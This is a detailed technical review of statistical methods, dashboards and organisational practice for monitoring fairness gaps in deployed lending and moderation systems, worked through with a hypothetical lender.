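Chugg and colleagues used data on credit defaults, income and health insurance to compare their betting test with two ways of repeating an ordinary fixed-size test. The first repeated the test on each new batch without correction. It was occasionally faster than the betting test, but only when its false-alarm rate was above 50%. The second halved the permitted false-alarm rate with each batch and was usually slower than the betting test. That correction is unusually harsh, since an overall rate of 5% leaves about 0.005% for the tenth batch. A lender that planned 52 weekly tests could allow each one about 0.1%, so the results probably overstate the betting test's advantage over a well-planned schedule.

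The method also works when the lender has group data for only some applicants, as long as the lender knows each applicant's chance of being sampled. It gives more weight to the kinds of people who were less likely to be sampled. In the insurance test, alerts came later when the sample favoured certain regions, but still sooner than the corrected fixed-size tests raised them on an even sample.

### Testing against a tolerated gap

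To test whether the gap exceeds 10 points instead of zero, Chugg and colleagues use two stakes, one for each direction, which they multiply after each pair by

1 + λ(d − 0.10) and 1 + λ(−d − 0.10)

The monitor sends an alert when either stake reaches 40, because the two tests split the 5% chance of a false alarm. If the true gap is 15 points and λ is 0.1, the alert comes after about 1,430 pairs, or three and a half weeks.

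Pairing wastes data here because it uses only 400 of group A's 1,600 weekly applicants. Chugg and colleagues also allow each bet to use averages of several decisions. If the lender compares the average of four decisions from group A with one decision from group B, the expected wait falls to just over two weeks. The wait is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the difference between the true gap and the tolerated gap, so a gap of 12 points would take about 14 weeks to detect.

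Software for this version must keep λ at or above zero. Chugg and colleagues give a range that includes negative values, which break the guarantee. With λ = −0.04 and a true gap of 8 points, the first stake would grow whenever the gap looked smaller than 10 points. It would reach 40 in about five months, and the lender would get an alert because its model was within the limit.

A long quiet period also delays the alert. Suppose the lender keeps λ at 0.1 and pairs single decisions. If the true gap stays at 8 points for ten weeks, the first stake shrinks by more than 80% a week. When the gap then jumps to 15 points, the stake first has to recover, and the alert takes about 21 weeks instead of three and a half. Adjusting λ helps, because a gambler who has found nothing bets very little. For the test against a gap of zero, Chugg and colleagues proved that an earlier fair period lengthens the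 delay by at most a constant factor. But they give no such guarantee for a gap that opens and later closes.

A simple remedy is to start a new stake every quarter. Each stake has at most a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, so the lender would average at most one false alarm every five years.

### An interval after every decision

Some organisations would rather see a running estimate than wait for an alert. Henzinger and colleagues compute one using tools from runtime verification, the study of how to check systems while they run. Their monitors treat the lender and its applicants as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one, with states such as "applicant from group B" or "loan granted". The probabilities of moving between states can be unknown, but they must stay the same over time.

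For the selection-rate gap, the monitor pairs decisions as the betting test does, averages the differences, and outputs an interval around that average after each pair. Henzinger and colleagues give formulas for two kinds of interval. A pointwise interval has a 95% chance of containing the true gap at any given moment, but over a long enough run it is almost certain to miss the gap at some point. With uniform intervals, there is a 95% chance that all of them contain the true gap, however long the monitor runs. Statisticians call a series of uniform intervals a confidence sequence. The table applies the formulas to the lender.

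| Time since launch | Pairs | Pointwise interval | Uniform interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 400 | ±14 points | ±30 points |
| One quarter | 5,200 | ±3.8 points | ±8.5 points |
| One year | 20,800 | ±1.9 points | ±4.3 points |

Uniform intervals are about twice as wide as pointwise ones because they stay valid no matter when someone checks them. If the lender sent an alert once the whole interval was above 10 points, a true gap of 15 points would take about 7 weeks to trigger it with pointwise intervals and 38 with uniform ones. The betting test takes three and a half weeks with the same pairs. The interval formulas are conservative because they use only the largest and smallest possible differences, not how much the differences actually vary.

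Computing time is no obstacle. In simulations of lending and college admissions on a 2017 laptop, each update took between 13 and 54 microseconds.

The monitors become far less useful when part of the system is hidden. In another lending simulation, Henzinger and colleagues hid features such as whether a borrower would default. The monitor then needed a limit on the "mixing time", roughly how long it takes for the system's starting point to stop affecting its behavior. This is because a lender might approve 90% of applicants for a long period, then 10% for an equally long one. A monitor that assumed a constant rate could report 90% with high confidence, although the long-run rate is 50%.

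The researchers could guarantee only that the mixing time was below about 171,000 steps. With that limit, narrowing the error on the selection-rate gap to 10 points would take about a trillion observations, or nearly ten million years at the lender's rate of 104,000 decisions a year. Most of that requirement comes from the cautious limit and from how the monitor combines errors when it divides one estimate by another. In a simpler example, a tighter limit gave much narrower intervals, but a real lender has no obvious way to work out its mixing time.

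### When decisions change the applicants

A fixed Markov chain also can't describe a lender whose decisions change people's later prospects. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor for this case, which tracks the difference between two groups' average credit scores as loans raise and lower those scores.

The monitor uses a "change function", a rule that gives the effect of each event on the group's average. In a lending example, a repaid loan raises the borrower's score by 1 point, so it raises the average of a group of N people by 1/N. A default lowers the average by the same amount. The monitor subtracts all earlier changes from each observed score, averages the results to estimate the group's starting average, and then adds the changes back to estimate the current average.

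Suppose a group has ten members, and the monitor records scores of 5, 7 and 6 from three successive applicants. Each of the first two repays before the next person applies, and each repayment raises the group's average by 0.1. Subtracting these increases from the later scores gives an estimated starting average of (5 + 6.9 + 5.8) ÷ 3 = 5.9. Adding back the total increase gives an estimated current average of 5.9 + 0.2 = 6.1.

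Henzinger and colleagues ran the monitor on simulated loans, where each update took about 3 microseconds. They compared a bank that maximised its own reward with one that also gave eligible applicants from both groups an equal chance of a loan. In the long run, the gap in credit scores was smaller at the bank that ignored fairness, because loans that people can't repay damage their credit. Someone watching only the selection-rate gap would miss this. The researchers also simulated an agency that divides its staff between locations to discover incidents, where each update took 28 microseconds.

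The change function is the weak point because credit bureaus don't publish an exact rule for how each repayment affects a score. If the assumed rule is wrong, its errors accumulate with every loan. The simulation also reveals repayment immediately, whereas the lender waits a year. This monitor suits systems with known rules, such as a benefits scheme with fixed penalty points, better than consumer credit.

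### Fairness so far and fairness in the long run

All of these methods need assumptions as soon as they go beyond the decisions in the log. Cano and colleagues show where the boundary lies. A monitor can track the average outcome so far with a single stored figure:

new average = (latest outcome + (t − 1) × old average) ÷ t

where t is the number of decisions. The result is exact however the world behaves, because it describes only what has already happened.

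No monitor can estimate the long-run average without assumptions, because a lender may change its behaviour after any number of decisions. The table shows what different assumptions make possible.

| Assumption about how approval chances change | What a monitor can estimate |
|---|---|
| None | Outcomes so far |
| They never change | Outcomes so far, present chances and the long run |
| They follow a Markov chain whose states are visible | Present chances and averages over a limited future |
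| They follow a partly hidden chain with a known limit on its mixing time | The long run |
| They shift by a known amount after each outcome | Present chances and their average so far |

The lender mostly cares whether an applicant from group B has a fair chance today. The log doesn't contain that information, so the lender can estimate it only by using one of the assumptions that cover present chances.

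### Choosing between the methods

The table shows the estimated performance of the main alert rules at the lender with a 10-point limit. Entries are the average time between false alarms for true gaps of 8 and 10 points, and the average delay before a correct alert for gaps of 12 and 15. The betting column assumes a fresh stake, a well-chosen λ and four decisions from group A for each one from group B.

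| True gap | Interval rule | CUSUM, alert at 10 points | CUSUM, alert at 5 points | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 5 years | over 200 years | 5 years | at most a 5% chance ever |
| 10 points | 9 months | 2 years | 5 months | at most a 5% chance ever |
| 12 points | 9 weeks | 10 weeks | 5 weeks | 14 weeks |
| 15 points | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |

Narla's alert level of 10 points is too cautious for this lender. With a level of 5 points, CUSUM gives about as many false alarms as the interval rule when the true gap is 8 points, and takes roughly half as long to detect a 12-point gap. It gives more false alarms when the true gap is exactly 10 points, but few people would consider an investigation at that gap a waste.

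CUSUM's false-alarm rates depend on an estimate of the weekly noise, and they will be wrong if applications come in clusters, for example after an advertising campaign. Its total also restarts whenever it reaches zero, so it will eventually raise a false alarm if the lender keeps running it. The betting test needs no estimate of the noise and limits the chance of a false alarm over its whole lifetime, but it reacts more slowly to small violations and can be very slow after a quiet period.

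CUSUM is the easiest to explain, since a manager can recalculate the total on paper and see which weeks contributed to it. An alert from a betting test is also easy to explain, since a model within the limit had at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever triggering it. The choice of λ is harder to defend, because two analysts with different betting strategies will get alerts on different days. Intervals are the most natural to chart, but pointwise and uniform intervals look the same there, and readers will tend to treat either kind as always right.

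A weekly CUSUM is the sensible choice for this lender's own risk team, which can tolerate an occasional wasted investigation. An outside auditor has more reason to use a betting-based test, because the auditor may accuse the lender of discrimination and checks the data at irregular times.

### Models that keep being updated

A lender that resets the accumulated evidence at each model update could unintentionally avoid alerts indefinitely. If the lender retrains its model every four weeks and resets the CUSUM total each time, a steady gap of 12 points adds only 4 points to the total before the next reset and never triggers an alert. It is safer to keep one total across all versions, because the lender's decisions affect applicants whichever version made them. A separate total for each version helps find the cause of a gap.

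The betting test needs no reset, because its guarantee holds even if the model changes at any time. Chugg and colleagues checked this on census data by running a fair model for 400 steps and then switching to an unfair one. The betting test kept its false-alarm rate within the limit, but the corrected fixed-size tests sometimes exceeded the 10% rate they were set to allow. Those tests assume that the order of the decisions doesn't matter, which stops being true when the data or the model changes.

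The problem is harder for outside auditors, because they may see the model only occasionally while its owner keeps changing it. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) study which updates leave an audited property unchanged and how few labelled cases an auditor needs to estimate it. A new version of the lender's model could refuse hundreds of people whom the old one approved and still approve 50% of group A and 42% of group B. Such an update would invalidate an earlier audit of individual decisions but not one of the 8-point gap.

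For the selection-rate gap, Ajarra and Basu derive limits on the number of cases an audit needs, and these limits hold for any population of applicants. They depend on the SP dimension (for "statistical parity", or equal selection rates), which measures how complex the permitted updates are. A lender that may replace its whole model has more options than one that may only move its cut-off, and more complex options make the audit harder. An auditor could save work by agreeing in advance which kinds of change the lender may make between audits. No such agreement covers an update that widens the gap, and the auditor will find one only by testing the new version or checking the live decision log.

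## What dashboards show and how people read them

Whoever receives an alert will probably open a dashboard to find out what happened. The table shows what a good dashboard would display in the week after the broker's advertising campaign, when the gap rose to 12 points.

| Element | What the lender would see |
|---|---|
| Trend line for each group | Group A steady at 50%, group B down from 42% to 38% |
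| Threshold line and violation mark | The gap is above the 10-point line, and the week is marked in red |
| Drill-down by application route | Group B's approval rate is still 46% in branches and 30% through the broker |
| Group sizes | Group B's broker applicants are up from 100 to 200, out of 400 |
| Uncertainty | The true gap is probably between 7 and 17 points |

The drill-down and the group sizes suggest that the cause is a shift of group B's applicants to the broker. The last row shows that the true gap may still be within the limit.

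### What two products display

DataRobot's *Fairness* describes two charts for a deployed model, one comparing groups and one showing their fairness scores over time. The first chart can scale scores so that the highest is 1, which would put group B at 0.76 that week. Bars are blue for groups above the customer's threshold and red for groups below it, according to DataRobot's *Per-Class Bias*. A bar is grey if the group has fewer than 100 rows, and a second rule greys out some groups of up to 1,000 rows. Users can see a group's size by hovering over its bar.

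Neither page mentions confidence intervals. A group of 200 applicants compared with one of 1,600 would probably get a solid red or blue bar, even though chance could move the measured gap by about 7 points in either direction.

Databricks stores its fairness figures in a table that customers can chart. Microsoft's documentation for Databricks on its cloud lists four fairness columns and a count of records, but no column for the uncertainty of a fairness figure. The software calculates these figures only for yes-or-no groupings, such as whether an applicant belongs to group B, and compares those people with everyone else. This can make the gap between two groups look smaller. Suppose a lender approves 50% of 1,000 applicants from group A, 42% of 400 from group B and 42% of 600 from group C. Group B is 8 points behind group A but only 5 points behind everyone else.

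The charts can also be out of date. Databricks' *Data profiling dashboard* explains that the Refresh button redraws the charts from stored figures without recalculating them. A manager who clicks it could still see last month's approvals, so the lender should label the chart with the date of the latest decision it includes.

Dashboards for deployed systems track live decisions, whereas toolkits such as Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360 usually evaluate a model on a fixed dataset, which suits a check before launch.

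### FairMon: one text for the rule and the chart

A chart and an alert can contradict each other if engineers set them up separately, for example if the chart covers all applicants and the alert covers only those in branches. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a publicly available tool that produces both from the same text.

Users write the text in RTLola, a language for monitoring data as it arrives. Input streams carry the data, output streams calculate figures from it, and a trigger is a condition that produces a warning whenever it is true. For the lender's weekly gap, the trigger would be

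`trigger abs(approved.prob(given: group_a, over: 7d) - approved.prob(given: group_b, over: 7d)) > 0.1`

The first `prob` term is the share of group A's applicants whom the lender approved in the past seven days, and the second is the same share for group B. The software issues a warning when the two shares differ by more than 10 percentage points, as they did after the broker's campaign. A plain limit like this produces the frequent false alarms described earlier. FairMon can also apply shrinkage towards a value the user chooses, but the paper describes no confidence intervals.

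Short notes in the same text control the charts. One kind of note plots an output stream as a line, and another adds a dashed line at the threshold. If the user assigns a trigger to the same chart, red vertical bars mark the times when the trigger's condition was true.

The rule and the chart are only partly linked. In the paper's example, the limit of 0.1 is set separately in the note that draws the dashed line and in the trigger, so an engineer who changed only one would get red bars that don't match the line. The example also replaces missing values with zero, so if no group had any data, the chart would show a gap of zero, which looks like perfect equality.

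That example monitors COMPAS, the reoffending tool described earlier. Among people who reoffended within two years, it compares the share of each group that COMPAS had rated high-risk. The original RTLola code was 30 lines long. It counted the days since each person's assessment, checked for a new offence, kept two running totals for each group and divided one by the other. Baumeister and colleagues added operators that calculate conditional probabilities directly, which cut the code to 13 lines and the number of output streams from seven to three.

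Shorter code should be easier for a lawyer or risk manager to check, though the paper doesn't report testing this with such users. As printed, the long version counts each person only after the full two years, while the short version updates the rate at each new offence. The short version therefore gives results sooner, but its early figures mostly describe people who reoffended quickly.

### Automated moderation on Google Play

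Baumeister and colleagues also connected FairMon to the EU's public database of moderation decisions. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to submit a "statement of reasons" whenever they remove or restrict content. The European Commission's *API and Schema* includes fields for the content's language, the type of restriction and whether the decision was fully or partly automated.

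*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) analysed 353 million records that eight social media platforms submitted to the database in its first 100 days. FairMon can retrieve only the records a rule needs. For one rule about Instagram, this cut the time to load a day's data from 111 minutes to 8.

The researchers charted what share of moderation decisions on the Google Play app store were automated each day in December 2025. The share stayed above 90% all month for Italian and English. For German it fluctuated, often falling below 80% but coming close to 100% at weekends.

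The weekend pattern suggests that people review German content mainly from Monday to Friday. If software made 90 German decisions every day and people made 30 more on weekdays, the automated share would be 75% on weekdays and 100% at weekends, with no change in the software. Baumeister and colleagues suggest that the differences between languages may come from a shortage of fluent moderators and too much reliance on automation. That might explain high automation in a language few moderators speak, but it probably doesn't explain it in English.

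The chart is good evidence that Google Play's moderation process differed between languages, but it doesn't show whether German speakers were treated better or worse. Human reviewers may correct the software's mistakes or make their own, and outsiders can't tell which because the database leaves out the moderated content. It also has no record of content that Google Play left alone, so nobody can use it to compare how often the store restricted German and Italian content. Language is also only a rough indicator of nationality or ethnicity.

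The calculation is hard to check. The appendix that should contain the language rule repeats the COMPAS rule instead, so readers can't see how the language rule treated partly automated decisions. The paper also omits daily totals, which matter because with only 20 German decisions in a day, five manual ones would lower the automated share to 75%. The data also come from the platforms themselves. *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025), a study of 439 million statements from eight platforms, found inconsistent reporting and a lack of language-specific data.

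### How well people understand the figures

The most detailed recent test of a fairness dashboard is *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built FairAware, a snapshot dashboard for hiring, and tested it online with 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers. It showed results from a system that recommends vacancies to job seekers, using 10,000 invented candidates. The researchers had deliberately put women, older people and people who didn't speak the local language at a disadvantage, so they knew which biases there were to find.

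Participants first had to choose a characteristic, such as age, and name the group with the most bias. Of the 70 participants, 42 answered correctly, 14 gave unclear answers, such as "gender" instead of "female", and 14 were wrong. Participants who spent longer on the task did better, but those who understood the figures better did no better than the others. The dashboard showed which group had the worst score, so people could name that group without knowing what the score meant.

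After using the dashboard for about 17 minutes, only 43 of the 70 participants picked the correct meaning of an impact ratio of 0.75 from a list. Of those 43, 16 scored zero when asked to explain the ratio in their own words, even though the list was still visible. The median score on the full comprehension test rose only from 40% to 43%.

People's ratings of their own understanding of the dashboard correlated only weakly with their test scores (0.26) and more strongly with their familiarity with fairness metrics (0.51). Human-resources staff scored no better than job seekers. The paper's discussion contains a similar mistake. It describes a high impact ratio as a sign of unfairness, but under the paper's own definition a low ratio is the warning sign.

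FairAware also combines four metrics into an overall fairness score, using weights that the user chooses. If a group scored 100% on three metrics and 30% on the fourth, equal weights would give about 83%. Cutting the fourth metric's weight to 10% would raise the score to 93%, even though the decisions stayed the same. In design interviews, one person took a score of 77% to mean that 77 out of 100 people were treated fairly. Two of the five interviewees missed a warning that a group was too small and interpreted its results as usual. The designers then hid the results for such groups, which is safer than relying on a warning.

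Specialists also take shortcuts when they use fairness tools. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) describes how 11 practitioners used Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 on a model for deciding which school pupils needed tutoring. Most copied code from the toolkits' examples, so they often measured whatever the examples measured. Only one tried to think through the consequences of choosing a particular metric or sensitive characteristic. Of the seven who had set out to predict a number, such as a grade, five switched to predicting a category because the toolkits supported that better.

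This suggests that people will rely on whichever metric a dashboard shows first, but none of these studies tested that by changing the order of the metrics. The lender should still choose its main metric deliberately and put the approval rates next to it.

The evidence that a green status creates false confidence is also indirect. HCL Software's *Viewing Fairness Metrics* describes a chart that highlights the acceptable range in green, but a figure can be in that range because the group is small or the threshold is loose. In the toolkit study, one participant was uneasy about Fairlearn until they saw its dashboard, and then immediately felt more comfortable using it.

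Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence that design affects trust. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, they ran experiments in which 818 non-experts saw charts explaining a model's decisions about individual loans. Clearer charts made people notice more bias and trust the model less. Making the model fairer raised trust by 0.44 standard deviations. Changing the chart so that people noticed less bias also raised trust, by 0.19 standard deviations, although the model was just as biased. These charts explained single decisions, so the effect may differ in size on a monitoring dashboard.

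A falling trust score could therefore mean that a dashboard is working. The lender would learn more by testing whether its staff understand the dashboard than by asking them whether it is clear. Verheyden and colleagues recommend building short questions into the tool, such as whether the overall score would rise or fall if one group's result got worse. All of these studies used short sessions with nothing at stake, and people who read the same dashboard every week may get better at it or stop looking closely.

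### Who should see the dashboard

Inside the company, the risk team needs the drill-down, while the board may need only the quarterly trend and how many more approvals group B would get at group A's approval rate. Fewer people should be able to change the settings than view the dashboard. DataRobot lets only a deployment's owners change its fairness settings, although other users can choose which notifications they receive.

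Applicants could also contribute, because they may want to monitor things the lender has not considered. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) asked people without AI expertise to assess a credit-rating model in sessions of nearly two hours with a researcher. The 26 people in the analysis considered many characteristics that the law doesn't protect and set stricter thresholds than experts usually do. Some wanted to design their own metrics. The researchers left out four others, who judged fairness by which facts the model should use rather than by its results, so a chart of approval rates would not have addressed their concerns.

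Publishing the figures lets outsiders find patterns that the company has missed or prefers not to discuss. Baumeister and colleagues did not need Google's permission to study its moderation decisions. But public figures are often less detailed. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the database's dashboard has no breakdown by language or country, so repeating the Google Play analysis requires the underlying records. The Commission removes the daily files from public download after 18 months, while the dashboard keeps summary statistics for five years. Unless the Commission adds a language breakdown to the dashboard, the public will no longer be able to check the December 2025 result after about June 2027.

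The case against publication is strongest for live figures. Under a plain four-fifths limit, the lender would get about 12 false alarms a year, and each could become a news story before anyone had checked it. Detailed tables could expose individuals in small groups. A company that expects bad publicity may also measure less, or choose a metric that makes it look good.

Quarterly publication avoids most of these problems. The lender could publish each group's approval rate and number of applicants, the gap with its margin of error, and the threshold with the date of any change. It should withhold figures for very small groups and say that it has done so. Regulators could see more detail under confidentiality rules.

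## Responding to an alert and keeping the monitoring working

An alert about a 12-point gap in approval rates doesn't show the lender's risk team what caused it. Software now does most of the detecting and alerting, but current tools help least with finding the cause, and people still do most of that work. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic papers, product websites and other sources. The most common problem, reported in 31 of them, was difficulty tracing a fault to the component that caused it.

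### Finding the cause

It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least effort and could show that the others would be pointless. For example, an analyst who compares two versions of a model using a faulty log will get a faulty comparison.

| Order | Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Broken data | Compare the number of entries with the number of decision IDs, and look for a jump in blank inputs or missing group labels |
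| 2 | Too small a sample | Calculate how often chance would produce a gap this large |
| 3 | Changed applicants | Apply the usual mix of applicants to this week's approval rates |
| 4 | Changed model or cut-off | Run this week's applications through the previous version |
| 5 | Changed human decisions | Compare the gap in the model's recommendations with the gap in final decisions |

Suppose a software fault recorded 42 of group B's refusals twice. The log would show 168 approvals among 442 entries, or 38%, and a gap of 12 points, although the lender had treated everyone as usual. Counting the different decision IDs for group B would reveal the problem in minutes, because there would be only 400.

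Even if the data are sound, the gap may be due to chance. If the true gap is 8 points, the lender will measure a gap of 12 points or more in about 7% of weeks, or nearly four times a year. If the lender combines two weeks of data, the probability falls to about 2%. An alert based on a small sample should stay open until there are enough decisions to judge whether the gap is due to chance.

To check whether a change in applicants explains the wider gap in the week after the broker's campaign, the lender can recalculate group B's approval rate using the usual mix of branch and broker applicants, a method statisticians call standardisation. That week, the lender still approved 46% of group B's branch applicants and 30% of those who came through the broker. If three quarters of group B's applicants had come through branches as usual, the group's approval rate would have been 0.75 × 46% + 0.25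 × 30% = 42%. This is the normal rate, so the shift to the broker explains the whole increase in the gap.

The last two checks use the inputs and recommendations in the decision log. If the previous model would have produced a gap of 8 points on this week's applications and the new one produces 12, the update is the cause. If the model's recommendations are as even as before but the final decisions are not, the loan officers' decisions have changed.

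Several causes can act at once. If a new model went live in the same week as the broker's campaign, the share of the increase attributed to each may depend on which one the analyst adjusts for first. The analyst should try both orders and report both results.

### When the gap comes from the product mix

Standardisation can also hide a gap that deserves attention. Suppose the lender offers secured loans, which are backed by something it can take if the borrower defaults, such as a car, and unsecured loans, which are not. It approves 60% of applications for secured loans and 30% of those for unsecured loans, regardless of the applicant's group.

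| | Secured loans | Unsecured loans | All loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 640 of 1,067 approved (60%) | 160 of 533 approved (30%) | 800 of 1,600 approved (50%) |
| Group B | 96 of 160 approved (60%) | 72 of 240 approved (30%) | 168 of 400 approved (42%) |

Two thirds of group A's applications are for secured loans, compared with 40% of group B's. The overall approval rates are therefore

A: 2/3 × 60% + 1/3 × 30% = 50%

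B: 0.40 × 60% + 0.60 × 30% = 42%

As with the small and large loans earlier, there is no gap within either product.

An analyst might close the alert at this point without asking why group B applies for so many unsecured loans. Its members may have less to offer as security, but staff may also be steering them toward unsecured loans. Suppose two thirds of group B's applicants, about 267 people, first asked for a secured loan, and loan officers talked 107 of them into applying for an unsecured one. Each of the 107 then had a 30% chance of approval instead of 60%, so group B lost about 32 approvals a week, which accounts for the entire gap. The discrimination would have happened before the model scored anyone, and a dashboard that reports each product separately would show nothing wrong.

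To check for steering, the lender needs to log which product each person first asked about. It can also compare applicants who own similar assets, or send testers with the same finances from both groups to ask for a loan.

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes two tests that would probably give opposite results here. CONDOR, which is designed for rankings such as a list of applicants in order of score, measures whether rank and group are still related after removing the part of each that relevant facts about the applicants can predict. If the analyst counts loan type as a relevant fact, CONDOR should find no remaining relationship. The Equal Treatment Inspector measures how much each input contributed to each applicant's score, then trains a second model to predict the applicant's group from those contributions. If the second model does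 better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the scoring model treats the groups differently. This test would probably flag a lender whose model uses loan type, because loan type lowers scores more often in group B.

Neither test can show whether loan type is a fair basis for a decision. If staff discriminated by steering applicants toward certain loan types, adjusting for loan type will hide that discrimination in the results.

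### Choosing a response

The right response depends on the cause.

| Response | When it fits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back to the previous model | The gap opened with an update | The old model may not suit current applicants or data |
| Retrain the model | Applicants or outcomes have changed for good | The new model may widen the gap |
| Add human review | Many disputed cases are close to the cut-off | Reviewers are expensive and may be biased |
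| Suspend the model | The harm is serious and a safe fallback exists | The fallback may be less fair |
| Set a separate cut-off for each group | The lender wants to close the gap directly | It may be illegal |

Rolling back to the old model is quick if the lender has kept it, but it doesn't help when the cause is a broken data feed or a broker's campaign. Retraining takes longer and doesn't reliably narrow a gap. In the surgical study by Davis and colleagues, retraining changed overall performance more than the gaps between groups. A lender that retrains automatically after every alert could also train the new model on the faulty data that caused the alert. Naveed and colleagues found that automated responses usually carry out a preset action whatever the cause.

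If each human review takes 20 minutes, checking all 1,032 weekly refusals would take 344 hours, the work of about nine full-time staff. Reviewing only applicants who scored just below the cut-off would take much less time. Reviewing only group B's refusals would give its applicants a second chance that group A's don't get, which creates much the same legal risk as separate cut-offs.

Suspending the model protects people only if the alternative is better. Loan officers working without it might produce a larger gap, and if the lender stopped lending, 968 people a week would lose loans they would normally get. An organisation can stop using a system more easily if it does not yet depend on it, as when Amsterdam ended its welfare pilot.

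Separate cut-offs are the most direct way to close the gap, but they carry the most legal risk. Title VII expressly forbids US employers from using different cut-off scores for different races or sexes in employment tests. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally forbids lenders from treating applicants differently because of race or sex. Doing nothing is also risky. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) explains that an employer can be liable for not adopting an alternative practice that would have reduced a disparity, and suggests that easy access to bias-reducing software might therefore create a legal duty to use it. US agencies have since come to oppose this kind of liability, but rejected applicants can still sue employers.

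A correction is safer if it applies the same rule to everyone. For example, the lender might drop an input that lowers group B's scores but does little to help predict repayment. In the steering example, none of the five responses would work. The lender would need to change how staff present its products and offer everyone who qualifies the choice of a secured loan.

The lender should also help the people it has already harmed. Of the 107 people steered each week, about 75 were refused. Only about 32 of those 75 would have got a loan if staff had not steered them, but the lender can't tell which ones, so it would have to invite all 75 to reapply.

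### How well separate cut-offs work

Narla used Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer to set separate cut-offs for the 21 combinations of model and dataset described earlier. The correction narrowed the selection-rate gap in nine of the 14 combinations where it began above 20 points, but widened it in three of the four where it began below 5 points.

Some of the failures came from how Narla measured the gap or chose the cut-offs. The table gives three examples, with gaps in percentage points before and after the correction.

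| Data and model | Original result | Result after a check | What the check changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 54.5 → 71.4 | 38.5 → 18.7 | Left out groups with fewer than 30 people |
| School results, random forest | 23.5 → 36.3 | 23.5 → 0.7 | Chose the cut-offs on records the model had not seen |
| Health survey, random forest | 8.9 → 25.3 | 8.6 → 3.7 | Chose the cut-offs on records the model had not seen |

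Narla measured the gap between the highest and lowest groups, regardless of group size. The COMPAS test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so a few people could determine the result. When Narla left out groups of fewer than 30, the correction narrowed 13 of the 14 large gaps. It did not narrow the gap in the random forest for school results, because that model had memorised its training records and cut-offs based on those records did not suit new pupils.

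Counting the repeated law-school data only once changes the original result from 9 of 14 to either 6 of 11 or 7 of 12, depending on which of the two versions of the data is kept.

The evidence that corrections harm nearly fair models is weak. The three gaps grew by only about 0.1, 1.1 and 2.2 points, and the two larger increases came from a single set of farm loans, where the groups were types of business, not people. There is also little evidence about how corrections affect gaps the size of this lender's. Only three combinations started with gaps between 5 and 20 points, all from the same health survey. The correction narrowed the gap in two of them, and in the third once Narla chose the cut-offs on unseen records.

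The side effects of the correction varied. On the law-school data, it cut the gap by 96 to 97% for three models, but one of them lost 15.9 points of accuracy while another lost only 1 point. Some of that loss may be unrelated to fairness, because the tool also changed the models' objective from ordinary accuracy to one that weights both outcomes equally. In the farm-loan data, where 5% of borrowers defaulted, one corrected model predicted default for 16 to 19% of borrowers, up from about 2%.

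ThresholdOptimizer also makes some decisions partly at random, and Narla at first got different results from identical runs. Two applicants from the same group with the same score could therefore get different answers. A lender using the tool would have to explain this to the applicant it refused and log the random seed to be able to reproduce the decision.

### How a response changes later data

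A response to an alert can seem to work when it has had no effect. Suppose the true gap stays at 8 points and the lender investigates every week in which the measured gap exceeds 10. The measured gap in those weeks will average about 11.6 points, because they are the weeks in which chance made it unusually large. The following week's measured gap will average 8 points whether or not anyone acts. A manager who retrained the model after each alert would see an average improvement of 3.6 points and might credit the retraining. To learn whether a change helps, the lender could introduce it in half of its branches, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest.

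A good response can also seem to fail at first. If the lender reduces the true gap from 12 points to 8, a four-week sliding window will show about 11 points after one week and 10 after two. Someone who expected an immediate drop might make an unnecessary second change. The lender should log the date of each response and mark it on the chart.

Responses affect the outcome data as well. Suppose the lender changes its rules to approve 32 more people from group B each week, and 24 of them repay. Before the change, about 154 of group B's 168 borrowers repaid, and now 178 of 200 do. The group's default rate rises from 8% to 11%, and an analyst who doesn't know about the change could mistake this for a decline in the model's accuracy. But the change also gives the lender useful data on repayment among people it used to refuse.

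Stricter responses have the opposite effect. If the lender stops accepting applications from the broker, it will learn nothing more about how the broker's customers repay. Later models will have less data on these customers, and the lender will have less evidence for deciding whether to accept the broker's applications again.

### Ownership and alert fatigue

Monitoring needs people with the time and authority to respond. In the 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues, 30 sources reported unclear responsibilities or missing skills, but only 10 offered anything to address the problem. Rao and colleagues list the question of who should do the monitoring as still open in the field. Naveed and colleagues recommend that organisations decide who is responsible for each monitor, who investigates its alerts and who can approve a response. This lender could name an analyst who must open each alert within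 two working days, and a manager outside the sales team who can pause the model. Both need deputies, because a feed can break while they are on holiday.

People pay less attention to alerts when most are false. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 91 practitioners in 11 countries. When asked about the difficulties of monitoring, they most often described extra work and cost, including fatigue from false alarms. About 40% of the practitioners needed three days or more to find and fix a problem. Fairness violations made up only 8% of the problems they reported, and few monitored fairness. The survey is a rough guide to monitoring at lenders, because only about a third of respondents answered the question about difficulties and more had worked in education than in any other field.

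The survey also summarises earlier interview studies. In one, 13 practitioners asked for meaningful alerts that would not overload them. In another, 18 engineers described maintaining live models as largely manual work, and investigating alerts was among their main difficulties.

For this lender, a plain four-fifths limit produces about 12 false alarms a year. If one real problem also occurs, only one of the 13 alerts deserves action. If each false alarm led to a full $20,000 investigation, the lender would waste $240,000 a year. A well-tuned CUSUM would give about one false alarm every five years under the same conditions, costing an average of $4,000 a year.

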